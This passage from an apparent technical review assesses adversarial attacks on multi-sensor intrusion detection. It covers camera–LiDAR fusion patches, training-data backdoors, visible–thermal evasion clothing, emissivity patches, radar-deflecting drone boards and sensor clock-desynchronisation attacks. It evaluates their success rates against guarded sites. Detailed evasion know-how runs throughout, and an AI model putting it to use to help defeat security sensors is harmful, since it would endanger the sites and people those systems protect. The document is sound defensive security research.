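| Only LiDAR points on cars | 0.338 | 0.412 |

Training against attacks anywhere in the camera picture reduced the early-fusion detector's accuracy on unattacked Waymo data by 45 per cent. It also made the detector less accurate under camera attacks, except for attacks so strong that every model failed. Late fusion gained some protection, but only against attacks on the whole picture.

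In Wang and colleagues' tests, detectors trained against camera attacks did much worse under LiDAR attacks than the original detectors. Training against LiDAR attacks usually made camera attacks more effective too, though by less. One plausible reason is that a network that learns to rely less on one sensor has to rely more on the other, which gives false data from that other sensor more influence. Part of the effect has a simpler explanation, because a detector that starts at 0.200 has less accuracy to lose, and Wang and colleagues compared the scores under attack, not the size of each drop.

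Wang and colleagues think the detectors became too cautious. In one of their pictures, a detector trained against whole-picture attacks draws a box far larger than the car. Training with attacks confined to the cars did less harm, which suggests that unrealistic attacks make poor training material. An attacker at a fence can change their clothing but not the background, so a site would probably do better to train its detector against attacks confined to clothing.

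Attacking both sensors during training avoided some of these problems, but it improved robustness only slightly. It also left the retrained detectors more vulnerable to LiDAR attacks confined to cars than the original detectors were.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Wang and colleagues describe their KITTI results as highly consistent with those from Waymo, but whole-picture training reduced early fusion's ordinary accuracy by only 14 per cent on KITTI. It reduced the camera-only detector's by 22 per cent, so fusion was not clearly the cause. The tests were also small, with 202 scenes from Waymo and 118 from KITTI. The most relevant finding for a fixed site is that protecting one sensor can weaken another. Engineers could check for this on a visible–thermal system before installing it.

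### Patches aimed at the less informative sensor

In 3D object detectors that combine a camera with LiDAR, LiDAR usually contributes most of the accuracy. One version of the BEVFusion detector, for example, has a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with the camera alone. A printed pattern that only the camera can see should do little harm if attackers always have to corrupt the dominant sensor.

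Cheng and colleagues tested this on six camera-LiDAR detectors. They first calculated which parts of the camera image most influenced each detector. For four of the six, these were mostly the objects. The other two, both versions of BEVFusion, were sensitive across the whole scene, including the empty road.

They then tested a patch on the road in front of a car waiting at a traffic light. The mAP of one BEVFusion model fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and that of the other from 0.886 to 0.553. The drop was especially large for pedestrians, whose average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.24 in one model and 0.34 in the other. The other four detectors were almost unaffected. A patch on the target itself worked against all six. It reduced a vehicle's average confidence score from 0.728 to 0.156, below the 0.3 the researchers required for a detection, and barely changed other objects' scores.

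The difference seems to come from the part of the network that processes camera images. Both BEVFusion models use a transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image, while several of the others use a convolutional network, whose early layers process small neighbourhoods. When Cheng and colleagues retrained one BEVFusion model with a convolutional network, its sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. Two systems with the same sensors and similar accuracy in the absence of an attack can therefore differ greatly in how easily an attack on one sensor misleads them.

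The road patch is unusually relevant to surveillance because the car was stationary, so its camera saw a fixed background, as a pole-mounted camera does. With a patch on the ground, an intruder would also not have to wear or carry anything. The patch affected the detection of nearby objects regardless of their type, and in a driving simulator it reduced one BEVFusion model's accuracy by 53 to 66 per cent across four times of day.

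However, its range was short. A larger version of the patch reduced that model's accuracy by at least 59 per cent at distances of 7 to 9 metres, by 9 per cent at 9.5 metres and by almost nothing at 10 metres. Most perimeter cameras watch ground much farther away. The attack was also white-box, and the attacker needed recordings of the scene from both sensors. An outsider could film a fence from the road but would have trouble recording what the site's own LiDAR or thermal camera receives.

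In a partly physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three people near a printed patch and inserted the photographs into an existing driving recording, using LiDAR data from the original scene. The people's average score fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the pattern still works after being printed and photographed, but the LiDAR never scanned the people or the printed patch.

Cheng and colleagues did not test ordinary late fusion, in which each sensor has its own complete model. They note that a camera attack on such a system would change only the camera's result, and that the effect on the fused decision would depend on how much weight the system gives that result. Earlier researchers fooled Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system that uses late fusion, by attacking only its LiDAR. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the greater weight Apollo gives LiDAR results.

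Khan and colleagues describe a related attack in which false LiDAR data stay consistent with the camera picture. It works because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. If false LiDAR points lie on the same line of sight as a real car, the camera's box around the car appears to confirm them. A radar and a camera on one pole could have the same weakness, because the camera may confirm that somebody is in a certain direction without being able to check the distance the radar measures.

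### Image errors carried into three dimensions

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) measured whether the camera or the LiDAR was the weaker part of a fused detector. They designed an object to sit on a car's roof and hide the car from the detector, and added it digitally to recordings from KITTI and from XENITH, a larger driving dataset. The object always appeared in both the camera picture and the LiDAR data, but they optimised its shape and colours to mislead the part of the network that processes the camera picture, the part that processes LiDAR, or both. Each object had to work on every car in a dataset.

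The table gives the ASR, counting an attack as successful if the detector missed the car or reported an object that did not exist.

| Detector | Object optimised against | ASR on KITTI | ASR on XENITH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33% | 33% |
| Fused | Nothing (random object) | 8% | 9% |
| Fused | LiDAR part | 10% | 15% |
| Fused | Camera part | 28% | 50% |
| Fused | Both parts | 35% | 50% |

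Adding a camera made the detector much harder to fool through LiDAR, but the camera was an easier target. On XENITH the fused detector was more vulnerable overall than the LiDAR-only one, and nearly all of that vulnerability came through the camera. On KITTI the two detectors were about equally vulnerable. Like the results from Cheng and colleagues, this suggests that how easily an attacker can change a sensor's features can matter more than how informative the sensor is.

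Some of the false detections appeared far from the object on the roof. A camera pixel corresponds to a line of sight and does not give a distance. To combine the sensors, the network attaches each pixel's features to the LiDAR point on the same line. At the edge of an object, a shift of a few pixels can move that line from a car 10 metres away to a wall 60 metres away. The network then attaches the misleading camera features to the wall, and the detector may report a car there.

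Tu and colleagues give two causes for such shifts. The features at each pixel depend on a wider area of the image, so the object affects pixels outside its outline. A camera also captures an image almost instantly, while a LiDAR scans continuously, so on a moving vehicle the two record slightly different positions. At a fixed site only the intruder moves, which removes most of the timing problem, but the object still affects pixels outside its outline. A camera and a LiDAR watching a fence could therefore raise an alarm at the wrong distance and send the guards to the wrong place.

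This effect may be more about where false detections appear than how many there are. On XENITH, 11.8 per cent of attacks on the fused detector produced at least one false detection, compared with 10.7 per cent for the LiDAR-only detector. Objects also worked less well outside the dataset for which Tu and colleagues designed them, with an overall success rate of 17 to 18 per cent on the other dataset, about twice that of a random object.

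Training the detector against the rooftop object reduced the attack's success rate on XENITH from 50 to 15 per cent, with little loss of accuracy on normal data. This is a much better result than Wang and colleagues achieved, most likely because the training used a realistic object of limited size. That explanation fits their warning about unrealistic attacks, though the two teams also used different detectors.

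### Backdoors that start in one modality

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that one sensor can control the fused decision. The trained network works normally until that sensor picks up a chosen trigger, such as a particular object in the picture or a particular sound, and then gives the answer the attacker wants.

Suppose a visible–thermal network gives a person 3 points from each camera and raises an alarm when the total exceeds 2. An attacker adds training examples labeled "no person" in which the visible image shows a person and the trigger, while the thermal image shows the same person as usual. To fit these labels, training must adjust the weights until the trigger subtracts at least 4 points, enough to cancel the visible score and part of the thermal one. The added examples thus create a weakness that lets the visible input override the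 thermal input, whereas an adversarial patch relies on a weakness the network already has.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Han and colleagues on software that transcribes speech from both sound and video. Han and colleagues showed that an attack on the sound or the video could control the text the software produced. To limit how much training data they altered, they used a substitute model to estimate which examples would have the most influence and poisoned only those. Kapoor and colleagues report a high success rate but do not give a figure.

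Transcribing speech is very different from detecting an intruder, so the experiment shows only that this kind of control is possible in a fused network. Single-sensor experiments better indicate what might work as a trigger at a guarded site. Kapoor and colleagues list studies that used background noise, reflections of light and ordinary objects as triggers. An ordinary object would suit an intruder better than an adversarial patch because it wouldn't look strange to an operator.

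Few sites train their own detectors, so a backdoor would most likely come from an insider at the supplier or a pretrained model from a public source. A walk test would not reveal the backdoor unless the tester carried the trigger.

Using a separate network for each sensor limits what the trigger can do, because a trigger for the visible-light network cannot change the thermal network's output. The backdoor then suppresses detections from only one sensor, which is enough to prevent the alarm if both sensors must detect the intruder (an AND rule), but not if either detection is sufficient (an OR rule).

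## One object that deceives several sensors

At a site that applies an OR rule to a visible and a thermal camera, an intruder has to deceive both at once. Carrying two unrelated disguises is awkward because both have to work at the same distances and angles. Researchers have therefore tried to build single objects that deceive several sensors together. For visible and thermal cameras, the first were boards and patches, and later ones were complete outfits. Researchers working on self-driving cars have made objects that also fool LiDAR and radar.

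### Why a pattern for one camera means little to the other

A printed pattern works by reflecting different colours from different places. A thermal camera mostly records radiation that the surface itself emits, plus some that the surface reflects from its surroundings. For an opaque surface at absolute temperature $T$, in surroundings at temperature $T_s$, the radiation leaving each square metre is roughly

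$$j=\epsilon\sigma T^4+(1-\epsilon)\sigma T_s^4$$

Here $\sigma$ is a physical constant and $\epsilon$ is the surface's emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how readily it emits heat radiation. Cloth has an emissivity of about 0.95 and polished aluminium about 0.04, so the metal emits very little heat radiation and mainly reflects what reaches it from its surroundings.

Ordinary ink barely changes a shirt's temperature or emissivity, so the patch that Thys and colleagues printed would be almost blank in a thermal image. A warm pad under a coat shows up on a thermal camera but not on a visible-light camera.

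An attacker can make a thermal pattern without a power supply by putting materials of different emissivity side by side. If both are at temperature $T$, the radiation leaving them differs by

$$\Delta j=(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_2)\,\sigma\,(T^4-T_s^4)$$

With clothing at 30 °C and surroundings at 10 °C, aluminium gives off about 104 watts per square metre less than cloth and looks like a cold patch. With surroundings at 28 °C, the difference is only about 11 watts, and the pattern fades. The contrast also depends on which way the material faces, because a clear night sky, for example, is much colder than the ground.

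Thermal patterns are also coarser than printed ones. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, point out that heat spreads and that thermal cameras have few pixels and record one brightness value where a visible camera records three colours. Designs for thermal cameras therefore tend to use a few large shapes, while those for visible cameras rely on fine texture and colour. An object meant to deceive both cameras has to combine the two kinds of pattern without either spoiling the other.

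### From bulb boards to clothing

The first designs used heat sources. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which some of the same researchers built a board of small light bulbs that hid the person holding it from a thermal detector. They later extended the method to attack visible and thermal detectors at the same time, using printed paper for the visible pattern. The bulbs need power, and a person carrying the board is easy to notice.

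The same group also made clothing that needed no power, using a pattern of insulating squares that resembled a QR code. It took seven people 15 days to make, and the squares were on the outside and looked strange. Their 2026 version hides the insulation inside ordinary-looking clothes and evaded YOLOv9, a recent detector, in 80 per cent of indoor tests and 77 per cent of outdoor ones. With randomly placed insulation, the rates were 27 and 23 per cent, so most of the effect comes from the arrangement.

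Other thermal-only designs have similar or higher reported success rates. Hu and colleagues used one pattern of cold patches for every wearer, designed it without access to the detector's internals, and reported an ASR of 92.6 per cent in physical tests. *AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity can be changed electrically. The panel averaged 76.6 per cent with a fixed pattern, and switching patterns to suit the background raised this to as much as 91.6 per cent. These figures come from different detectors and test conditions, so they cannot be used to rank the designs. Thermal-only attacks matter even at a site that also has a visible-light camera, because that camera may contribute almost nothing on a dark night, and an intruder who can fool the thermal camera may not need a visible pattern.

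Several passive designs aim at both cameras:

- MAP, by Kim and colleagues in 2022, is a flat patch for a mid-fusion person detector.
- A "unified" patch by Wei and colleagues in 2023 relies on its outline. The material blocks body heat, so the same shape appears in both pictures.
- MIC, by Kim and colleagues in 2023, is clothing with transparent low-emissivity film over a printed pattern.
- *CDUPatch* (2025) uses printed colours alone, with a learned model of how each colour appears in infrared.

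Each has a drawback. The film on MIC blocks 30 per cent of the light and dulls the print underneath. Colours differ in infrared largely because they absorb different amounts of light and so warm up differently, which makes a colour-based patch dependent on lighting and wind. Flat patches work only when the camera sees them nearly face on. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, put the usable range of some earlier designs at 30 degrees to either side and 3 to 6 metres. An intruder who crosses a camera's view, climbs a fence and runs to a building will turn far beyond those angles.

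### Clothing for visible and thermal cameras

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues published their clothing study in May 2026. Their shirt and trousers combine printed fabric with thin aluminium film, and no spot has both. The film therefore does not dull the print, but each spot given to one camera's pattern is lost to the other's. They write the appearance of spot $i$ as

$$X_i=p_i\,[r_i,g_i,b_i,t_{body}]+(1-p_i)\,[r_f,g_f,b_f,t_f]$$

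where $p_i$ is 1 for fabric and 0 for film. The designer can choose the colours $r_i,g_i,b_i$ of the fabric, but its thermal brightness $t_{body}$ comes from the wearer's body heat. All four values for the film are fixed by the material.

Finding a good pattern is difficult because colours can change gradually, but each spot must be either film or fabric. During the search, the computer can treat a spot as half film and half fabric, but nobody can make such a spot. If the computer chooses colours to suit neighbouring spots that are half film, the pattern loses much of its effect when it finally rounds each spot to one material.

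To solve this, the researchers pick about 70 per cent of the spots at random at each step of the search, commit each of these to a material and adjust its colours. For the rest, they hold the colours still and adjust the choice of material. The selection changes at every step, so both patterns develop together under realistic conditions. In simulation, this method raised the clothing's evasion rate from between 46 and 88 per cent, depending on the detector, to at least 98.8 per cent for every detector.

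The simulation put the pattern on a 3D model of a person, seen from all sides at 2.5 to 20 metres, and pasted the result onto 500 pairs of real visible and thermal backgrounds. The white-box attack covered early, mid and late fusion, and a fourth arrangement in which a visible and a thermal detector work independently.

For the physical tests, five volunteers wore the clothing indoors and outdoors, at different times between morning and nightfall. The researchers filmed them from every side at 2 to 15 metres with a phone and a thermal camera, and extracted 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos.

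| Detector | ASR in simulation | Physical ASR | Missed in ordinary clothes | Otherwise detected people hidden by the clothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early fusion | 100% | 73.5% | 15.2% | 69% |
| Mid fusion | 100% | 76.5% | 19.6% | 71% |
| Late fusion | 99.8% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 75% |
| Separate visible | 98.8% | 61.2% | 9.4% | 57% |
| Separate thermal | 99.4% | 64.4% | 11.6% | 60% |
| Average | 99.6% | 71.0% | 14.2% | 66% |

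The last column corrects for people the detectors would have missed anyway, assuming they would have missed the same people in either outfit. This correction lowers the average from 71 to about 66 per cent, which is still a large effect. Clothing with a random arrangement of print and film did no better than ordinary clothes. The unified patch, which volunteers held in front of them, reached 21 to 33 per cent.

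The three fused detectors missed the wearer more often than either separate detector did, and late fusion missed most often. In the attacks on one sensor, late fusion could use the clean input from the other, but here both inputs were misleading. The comparison does not prove that fusion makes detection worse, because the separate detectors were versions of YOLOv11, a newer design than the fused ones.

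These results are the closest published match to an intruder at a site with two cameras, but the 5,220 pairs are not independent trials. Each video supplied about 45 of them at one-second intervals, and the same five people appeared throughout. The researchers also counted a person as detected only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.6 and its box overlapped the true one by at least half. A surveillance system with a lower threshold would probably have detected more people, and a badly placed box can still set off an alarm.

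Many perimeter cameras also watch people from much farther away than 15 metres, where a thermal camera may no longer resolve the film as separate patches. RAND's printed patches failed for that reason when the drone flew higher. However, a longer lens would make the pattern visible again, and an intruder has to pass close to some cameras to reach the building.

### Transfer to other detectors, and eight defences

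An intruder rarely knows which detector a site uses, so Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested in simulation whether a pattern optimised against one arrangement would also fool the others.

| Pattern optimised against | Early fusion | Mid fusion | Late fusion | Separate detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early fusion | 100% | 99.0% | 11.2% | 1.0% |
| Mid fusion | 81.8% | 100% | 39.0% | 0.4% |
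| Late fusion | 92.8% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Separate detectors | 61.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 98.4% |
| All four together | 99.8% | 100% | 99.4% | 96.2% |

Patterns designed for a fused detector almost never fooled the separate ones, even in a simulation that favours the attacker. A site that runs independent detectors would therefore have an advantage over an intruder who had prepared only for a fused one. The advantage disappears if the intruder optimises the clothing against all four arrangements, which takes more computing time but no extra material.

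The pattern optimised against all four also worked on detectors not used to design it. Its ASR was 94.8 per cent on an early-fusion detector, 76.4 per cent on a mid-fusion one, 97.4 per cent on a late-fusion one, and 99.0 per cent on a pair of separate detectors. However, these detectors date from 2016 to 2020, and some were easy to fool with almost anything. For example, patterns optimised against a single arrangement already evaded the late-fusion detector in 79 to 97 per cent of cases. The 0.4 to 1.0 per cent against YOLOv11 better indicates how badly transfer can fail when the unknown detector is modern.

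The researchers then tried eight defences, including adversarial training, several ways of cleaning the image, such as JPEG compression, and three recent methods designed to find or remove adversarial patches. The attack success rate stayed at 70 per cent or more against all of them. This figure must refer mainly to the simulation, since the physical rates for the separate detectors were below 70 per cent even without a defence. The researchers did not adapt the attack to the defences, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often. None of the eight defences compares the two cameras' outputs, though such a comparison might not help much when neither detects anyone.

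### The chance of evading both cameras

In physical tests, the attack succeeded against the visible detector 61.2 per cent of the time and against the thermal detector 64.4 per cent of the time. These separate rates don't establish how often both detectors would miss the intruder in the same image. Even if both rates apply to the same images, the share that both detectors miss could vary widely.

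Both detectors must have missed the person in at least 25.6 per cent of images, because their miss rates add up to 125.6 per cent. They cannot both have missed the person in more than 61.2 per cent, which is the visible detector's miss rate. If the misses are independent, both detectors missed the person in $0.612\times0.644$, or 39.4 per cent, of images.

| How the misses coincide | Both detectors miss (no alarm under OR) | At least one misses (no alarm under AND) |
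| --- | --- | --- |
| As seldom as possible | 25.6% | 100% |
| Independently | 39.4% | 86.2% |
| As often as possible | 61.2% | 64.4% |

For physical reasons, the overlap could be above or below 39.4 per cent. Some views, such as a steep angle or a fold across the chest, are bad for both patterns, which raises the overlap. But print and film have to share the limited space on the clothing, so a view dominated by film may work well on the thermal camera and poorly on the visible one, which lowers the overlap.

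With an OR rule, the clothing would prevent detection in at most 61.2 per cent of images, which is lower than the physical ASR against any of the three fused detectors. Two good detectors with an OR rule would therefore have done better in this test than the fused detectors, but with more nuisance alarms. With an AND rule, the same clothing would prevent detection in at least 64.4 per cent of images. When people wear ordinary clothes, the OR pair misses about 1 per cent of them and the AND pair about 20 per cent, if the two detectors' misses are independent. These are rates per image, and an intruder has to stay hidden through many images.

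### Patches designed around emissivity

*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, August 2026) argues that thermal patterns based on temperature are fragile because wind, sunlight and weather alter them, whereas emissivity is a property of the material. Its patch combines materials from a list of 26 metals, ceramics and other industrial products. Some pairs look alike to a visible camera but differ greatly in infrared. For example, a dark coated aluminium may have an emissivity of 0.25 and a similarly dark ceramic one of 0.85, so a patch that looks plain to the eye can have a bold thermal pattern.

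The material of each segment is again an all-or-nothing choice. Huang and colleagues use an evolutionary search, which tests a population of candidate patches, keeps the best and recombines them. The search scores each candidate on how well it fools the detector, how much it stands out and how large it is. It gradually gives more weight to simulated scenes in which the detector still finds the target, which raised the final success rate by about 15 percentage points.

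In simulation, a patch covering up to 30 per cent of the target achieved an ASR of 64 to 86 per cent across five detectors and three datasets. In the same group's tests, the unified patch achieved 31 to 52 per cent, and *CDUPatch* achieved 58 to 73 per cent on the four detectors with reported results. In a harder test with snowfields, deserts and cities at night, the new patch fell to 54–59 per cent and the unified patch to 15–21 per cent. Transfer was moderate, with patches optimised against other detectors fooling YOLOv11 in 36 to 41 per cent of cases.

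Huang and colleagues also give separate rates for each camera. Against YOLOv5, the patch succeeded on 64.2 per cent of visible images and 76.8 per cent of infrared ones, so it would evade both detectors in between 41.0 and 64.2 per cent of cases. The headline rates for YOLOv5, which were between 72.0 and 86.1 per cent on the three datasets, are too high to be the share of cases in which the patch evaded two separate detectors. A site that uses an OR rule should therefore expect a rate in the lower range.

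The claim that the thermal pattern survives changes in temperature is also weaker than it looks, because the simulation calculates brightness from $\epsilon\sigma T^4$ alone. Under that formula, a change in temperature makes the whole pattern brighter or darker but does not change the relative contrast. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that surfaces also reflect their surroundings, but they treat emission as dominant when the object is warmer than its surroundings.

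Reflection can greatly reduce this contrast. For Huang and colleagues' two dark materials at 20 °C, the simplified formula gives a difference of 251 watts per square metre, but the full formula, with surroundings at 15 °C, gives only 17. If the object and its surroundings are at the same temperature, the contrast vanishes. A parked car may keep a strong pattern when it faces a cold sky but lose it beside a wall at the car's own temperature. They tested the patch only in simulation, not with real thermal images.

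The study is less relevant to intruders on foot than the clothing is. Two of its three datasets consist of drone views, and the target in its method is a vehicle. A patch of metal and ceramic would suit a truck approaching a gate better than a person climbing a fence.

Camouflage may matter more than the last few points of attack success rate at a site where guards watch the video. Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, criticise earlier visible–thermal patches for their stark black and white blocks, which anyone would notice. Their patch imitates rust, dried mud or stains on the target's surface. The attack also needs the target to appear in a slightly different place in the infrared picture, a shift the researchers created by editing the image. The patch cannot cause this shift, so in practice the attacker would depend on an existing misalignment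 between the cameras.

### Shapes that fool a camera and a LiDAR

An object's shape affects both camera and LiDAR readings. A dent moves the points that the laser measures and changes the outline and shading in the camera image. Changing the object's colour hardly affects a LiDAR, and changing its emissivity has no useful effect on one.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, used a single object to challenge the assumption that at least one sensor will always be right. They started from a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and adjusted its surface until a self-driving car's software no longer detected it. They had to calculate how each small change in shape would affect both the camera picture and the laser points, given each sensor's position on the car. The finished cone looks slightly worn or broken. Somebody could make it dangerous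 by filling it with something heavy and leaving it in the road.

The white-box attack succeeded in at least 91 per cent of cases in simulation, across three types of object, 100 driving scenes and the fusion software of two open-source driving systems. Both systems use late fusion, with fixed rules for matching the two sensors' results and choosing which takes priority. Objects designed for one fusion algorithm fooled another about 75 per cent of the time. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none.

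The physical evidence is more limited. In a test with a full-size car, the LiDAR software missed a 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The test of both sensors together used a miniature scene, where the object evaded them at 17 to 18 of 20 positions. According to a later poster by Cao and colleagues, the best of six defences still left an attack success rate of 66 per cent. They expect that adding a radar, or more cameras and LiDARs in different places, would make such an object harder, but not impossible, to design.

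*AdvMTO* (2026) extends this approach to camera–LiDAR detectors that take past observations into account. It simulates what both sensors would have recorded of the adversarial object over a series of moments, so that the object's history is consistent with its present appearance.

These objects are less useful against a guarded site because they mostly hide only themselves. A cone that a detector misses is a hazard on a road, but it doesn't threaten a fence unless somebody is inside or behind it. Tu and colleagues did hide a whole car with an object on its roof, though with lower success rates. Unlike a LiDAR on a moving car, a fixed LiDAR can also compare each scan with a stored scan of the empty ground and flag anything new, whatever its shape and whether or not a neural network recognises it.

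### Adding radar

Adding radar defeats attacks that rely only on shape and colour, because radar responds to how much radio energy an object sends back. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) built the first object that misleads a camera, a LiDAR and a radar together, a board with a smooth metal surface and a coloured pattern. The metal reflects the radar's signal to one side like a tilted mirror, so less of the echo from the vehicle behind it returns to the radar. Radar software ignores echoes below a threshold set by the background noise, so the board only has to weaken the vehicle's echo enough and need not cover the whole vehicle. The colours mislead the camera's detector, and the board is positioned so that the laser points it adds and blocks mislead the LiDAR's detector. In a later poster, Zhu, Miao and colleagues trace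 the design to three earlier attacks, one for each sensor.

The researchers tested the attack on a real car that drove towards a parked one, from 30 metres away to 5, while two drones held two small boards between the cars. They counted the parked car as detected if any of the three sensors found it. This OR rule is the hardest test for the attacker. Before the attack, each sensor detected the car in at least 97 per cent of frames. With the boards in place, the LiDAR detected it in 4 per cent of 351 frames, the camera in 7 per cent and the radar in none. At least one sensor detected it in 10 per cent of frames, which gives an attack success rate of 90 per cent.

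When each sensor misses this often, the share of frames that both miss can be narrowed to within a few percentage points. One sensor made detections in 4 per cent of frames and the other in 7 per cent, so at least one made a detection in 7 to 11 per cent, and the attack succeeded against both in the remaining 89 to 93 per cent. The range for the clothing study is more than 35 percentage points wide because its attack succeeded much less often on each camera.

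In a second experiment, the researchers used 100 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset and simulated radar to compare their boards with an earlier rooftop object designed for camera–LiDAR systems. The table gives the share of cases in which each sensor still detected the car.

| Object | LiDAR | Camera | Radar | Any of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rooftop object for camera and LiDAR | 51% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
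| Boards in random positions | 93% | 45% | 88% | 99% |
| Boards in optimised positions | 2% | 3% | 1% | 6% |

The rooftop object nearly disabled the camera's detector and halved the performance of the LiDAR's, but it had no effect on the radar, so the attack fails under an OR rule, where detection by any one sensor is enough. This is good evidence that a sensor based on different physics can withstand an object that was not designed to fool it. The boards also depend heavily on their position, since they almost always failed when placed at random.

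Zhu, Miao and colleagues used the same method to estimate how much each sensor contributes to a fused decision. In one late-fusion system the shares were nearly equal, at 37 per cent for LiDAR, 35 for the camera and 28 for radar. Systems that fuse features relied heavily on one sensor. In BEVFusion, for example, LiDAR's share was 81 per cent. An attacker needs an object like these boards to fool a system that relies on all three sensors equally, but can use a simpler one against a system that relies mostly on one sensor.

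The boards would be harder to use against a fixed site. On a car, all three sensors sit close together and face the same direction, so one board can block the path between them and the target. A site can put its radar at one corner and its cameras at another, so a metal surface tilted to deflect the radar's signal may be in the wrong place for the cameras. The attack tolerated position errors of about 15 centimetres and tilts of 12 degrees. A hovering drone can easily stay within those limits, but a person climbing with a board on their back would have more trouble. Two drones hovering by a fence would also look suspicious.

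The attack would be easier in some respects for an intruder on foot, because a person returns a much weaker radar echo than a car and the attacker has less of it to deflect. The researchers also mounted boards disguised as advertisements directly on the target car, and each of the three sensors then detected the car in no more than 6 per cent of 138 frames. A vehicle approaching a gate could carry such signs without drawing much attention.

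### Sound, vibration and motion

None of these experiments included a microphone, a PIR sensor or a seismic sensor, so their success rates apply only to cameras, LiDAR and radar. Physics gives some idea of how the other sensors would respond to such an object.

A PIR sensor responds only to the total change in heat, so the arrangement of a thermal pattern doesn't affect it. If aluminium film covers a third of a person's clothing, and the clothing is at 30 °C in surroundings at 20 °C, the emissivity formula implies that the person's average contrast with the background falls by about a third. That is roughly the contrast of ordinary clothing 7 °C warmer than the surroundings. Bowen and colleagues report that some PIR sensors react to a difference of 1 °C, so such a sensor would probably still trigger. Clothing that insulated the whole body would weaken the signal more, but it would lack the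 pattern that fools the thermal camera's detector.

Clothing doesn't quiet footsteps or reduce the ground vibrations they cause, and stiff or bulky material may make the wearer noisier. An intruder's behaviour is more likely than any object to affect microphones and seismic sensors together. Moving very slowly, an old trick against PIR sensors, also makes footsteps quieter and their vibrations weaker. But it keeps the intruder in view of the cameras for longer, so an imperfect disguise is more likely to fail.

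## Attacks on timing, alignment, triggers and links

A disguise has to mislead every sensor that might detect the intruder. But the sensors at a site share a clock, a record of where each one points, and the cables or radio links that carry their data. Some rely on another sensor to switch them on or aim them. An attacker who disturbs one of these shared parts may not have to fool any individual sensor.

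### Pairing readings from different moments

Sensors do not take their readings at the same instants. A camera may take 30 pictures a second while a LiDAR completes 10 scans, so the fusion software has to choose which picture goes with which scan. The usual method is approximate time matching. Each reading carries a timestamp from its sensor's clock. For a picture stamped $t_C$, the software finds the scan with the closest timestamp $t_L$ and fuses the two if

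$$|t_C-t_L|\le\tau$$

where $\tau$ is a tolerance, such as 0.1 seconds. The software compares only the timestamps, not the contents. If one clock is wrong, it may pair a picture of somebody at the fence with a scan from before they arrived.

A timing offset of half a second between two sensors shifts a person walking at 2 metres per second by 1 metre from one view to the other. A person is about half a metre wide, so the two boxes around them do not overlap. Late-fusion software that requires an overlap of 0.5 stops matching the boxes once they are a third of a body width apart, a distance a person walks in less than a tenth of a second. The offset has less effect on someone walking straight towards both sensors because they hardly move sideways in either view.

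This kind of error mainly affects systems that compare positions or fuse the data before detection. It cannot prevent an alarm under an OR rule, which does not require the readings to match. A dual-technology sensor that allows a few seconds between its two detections would also tolerate a half-second error.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) measures the damage that timing attacks do to driving software. Its attack, DejaVu, changes the timing of images and scans but not their content. The attacker can take over the clock that all the devices follow, alter the timestamps in a compromised sensor, or impersonate a sensor and resend old data with new timestamps. All three methods require access to the vehicle's network.

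The researchers demonstrated the clock takeover on a test network of four small computers. The malicious computer advertised its clock as the best, and the others accepted it as their time source, as the protocol requires. It then repeatedly set the time back by a fraction of a second. The fusion software kept accepting pairs of readings whose timestamps were within 0.1 seconds of each other, although the sensors had recorded them further apart.

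Shahriar and colleagues delayed recorded data by whole frames to measure the effect on detection. They tested the MVXNet detector on the KITTI dataset, where one frame lasts about 0.1 seconds, and BEVFusion on the nuScenes dataset.

| Detector and object | mAP without delay | mAP with LiDAR one frame late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MVXNet, cars | 0.841 | 0.097 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 0.876 | 0.342 |
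| BEVFusion, cars | 0.888 | 0.305 |
| BEVFusion, pedestrians | 0.881 | 0.572 |

Delaying the camera instead had almost no effect on MVXNet and reduced BEVFusion's score for cars by only 7.4 per cent.

Much of the loss probably comes from the networks reporting cars where they used to be, rather than from the mismatch between picture and scan. When both of BEVFusion's inputs were one frame late, and therefore matched each other, its score for cars fell even further, to 0.096. At 50 km/h, a LiDAR on a car travels 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second, so even parked cars appear in the wrong place. KITTI's usual scoring requires a car's box to overlap the true one by 70 per cent, and a box 4 metres long fails that test if it is about 0.7 metres too far forward or back.

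A LiDAR on a pole does not move, and a person walking at 2 metres per second covers 0.2 metres in one KITTI frame. An alarm that puts an intruder 0.2 metres from their true position is still useful. The scores in the table therefore overstate the effect of the same delay at a fence. A longer delay, however, could separate the two views of an intruder.

Tracking depended more on the camera. Shahriar and colleagues measured performance with multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which has a maximum of 1 and falls with every missed object, false detection and change of identity. A three-frame camera delay reduced MOTA for cars by 73 per cent. Delaying both inputs by five frames kept events in order and reduced it by only 1.4 per cent, but random delays in both scrambled the order and reduced it by 60.5 per cent.

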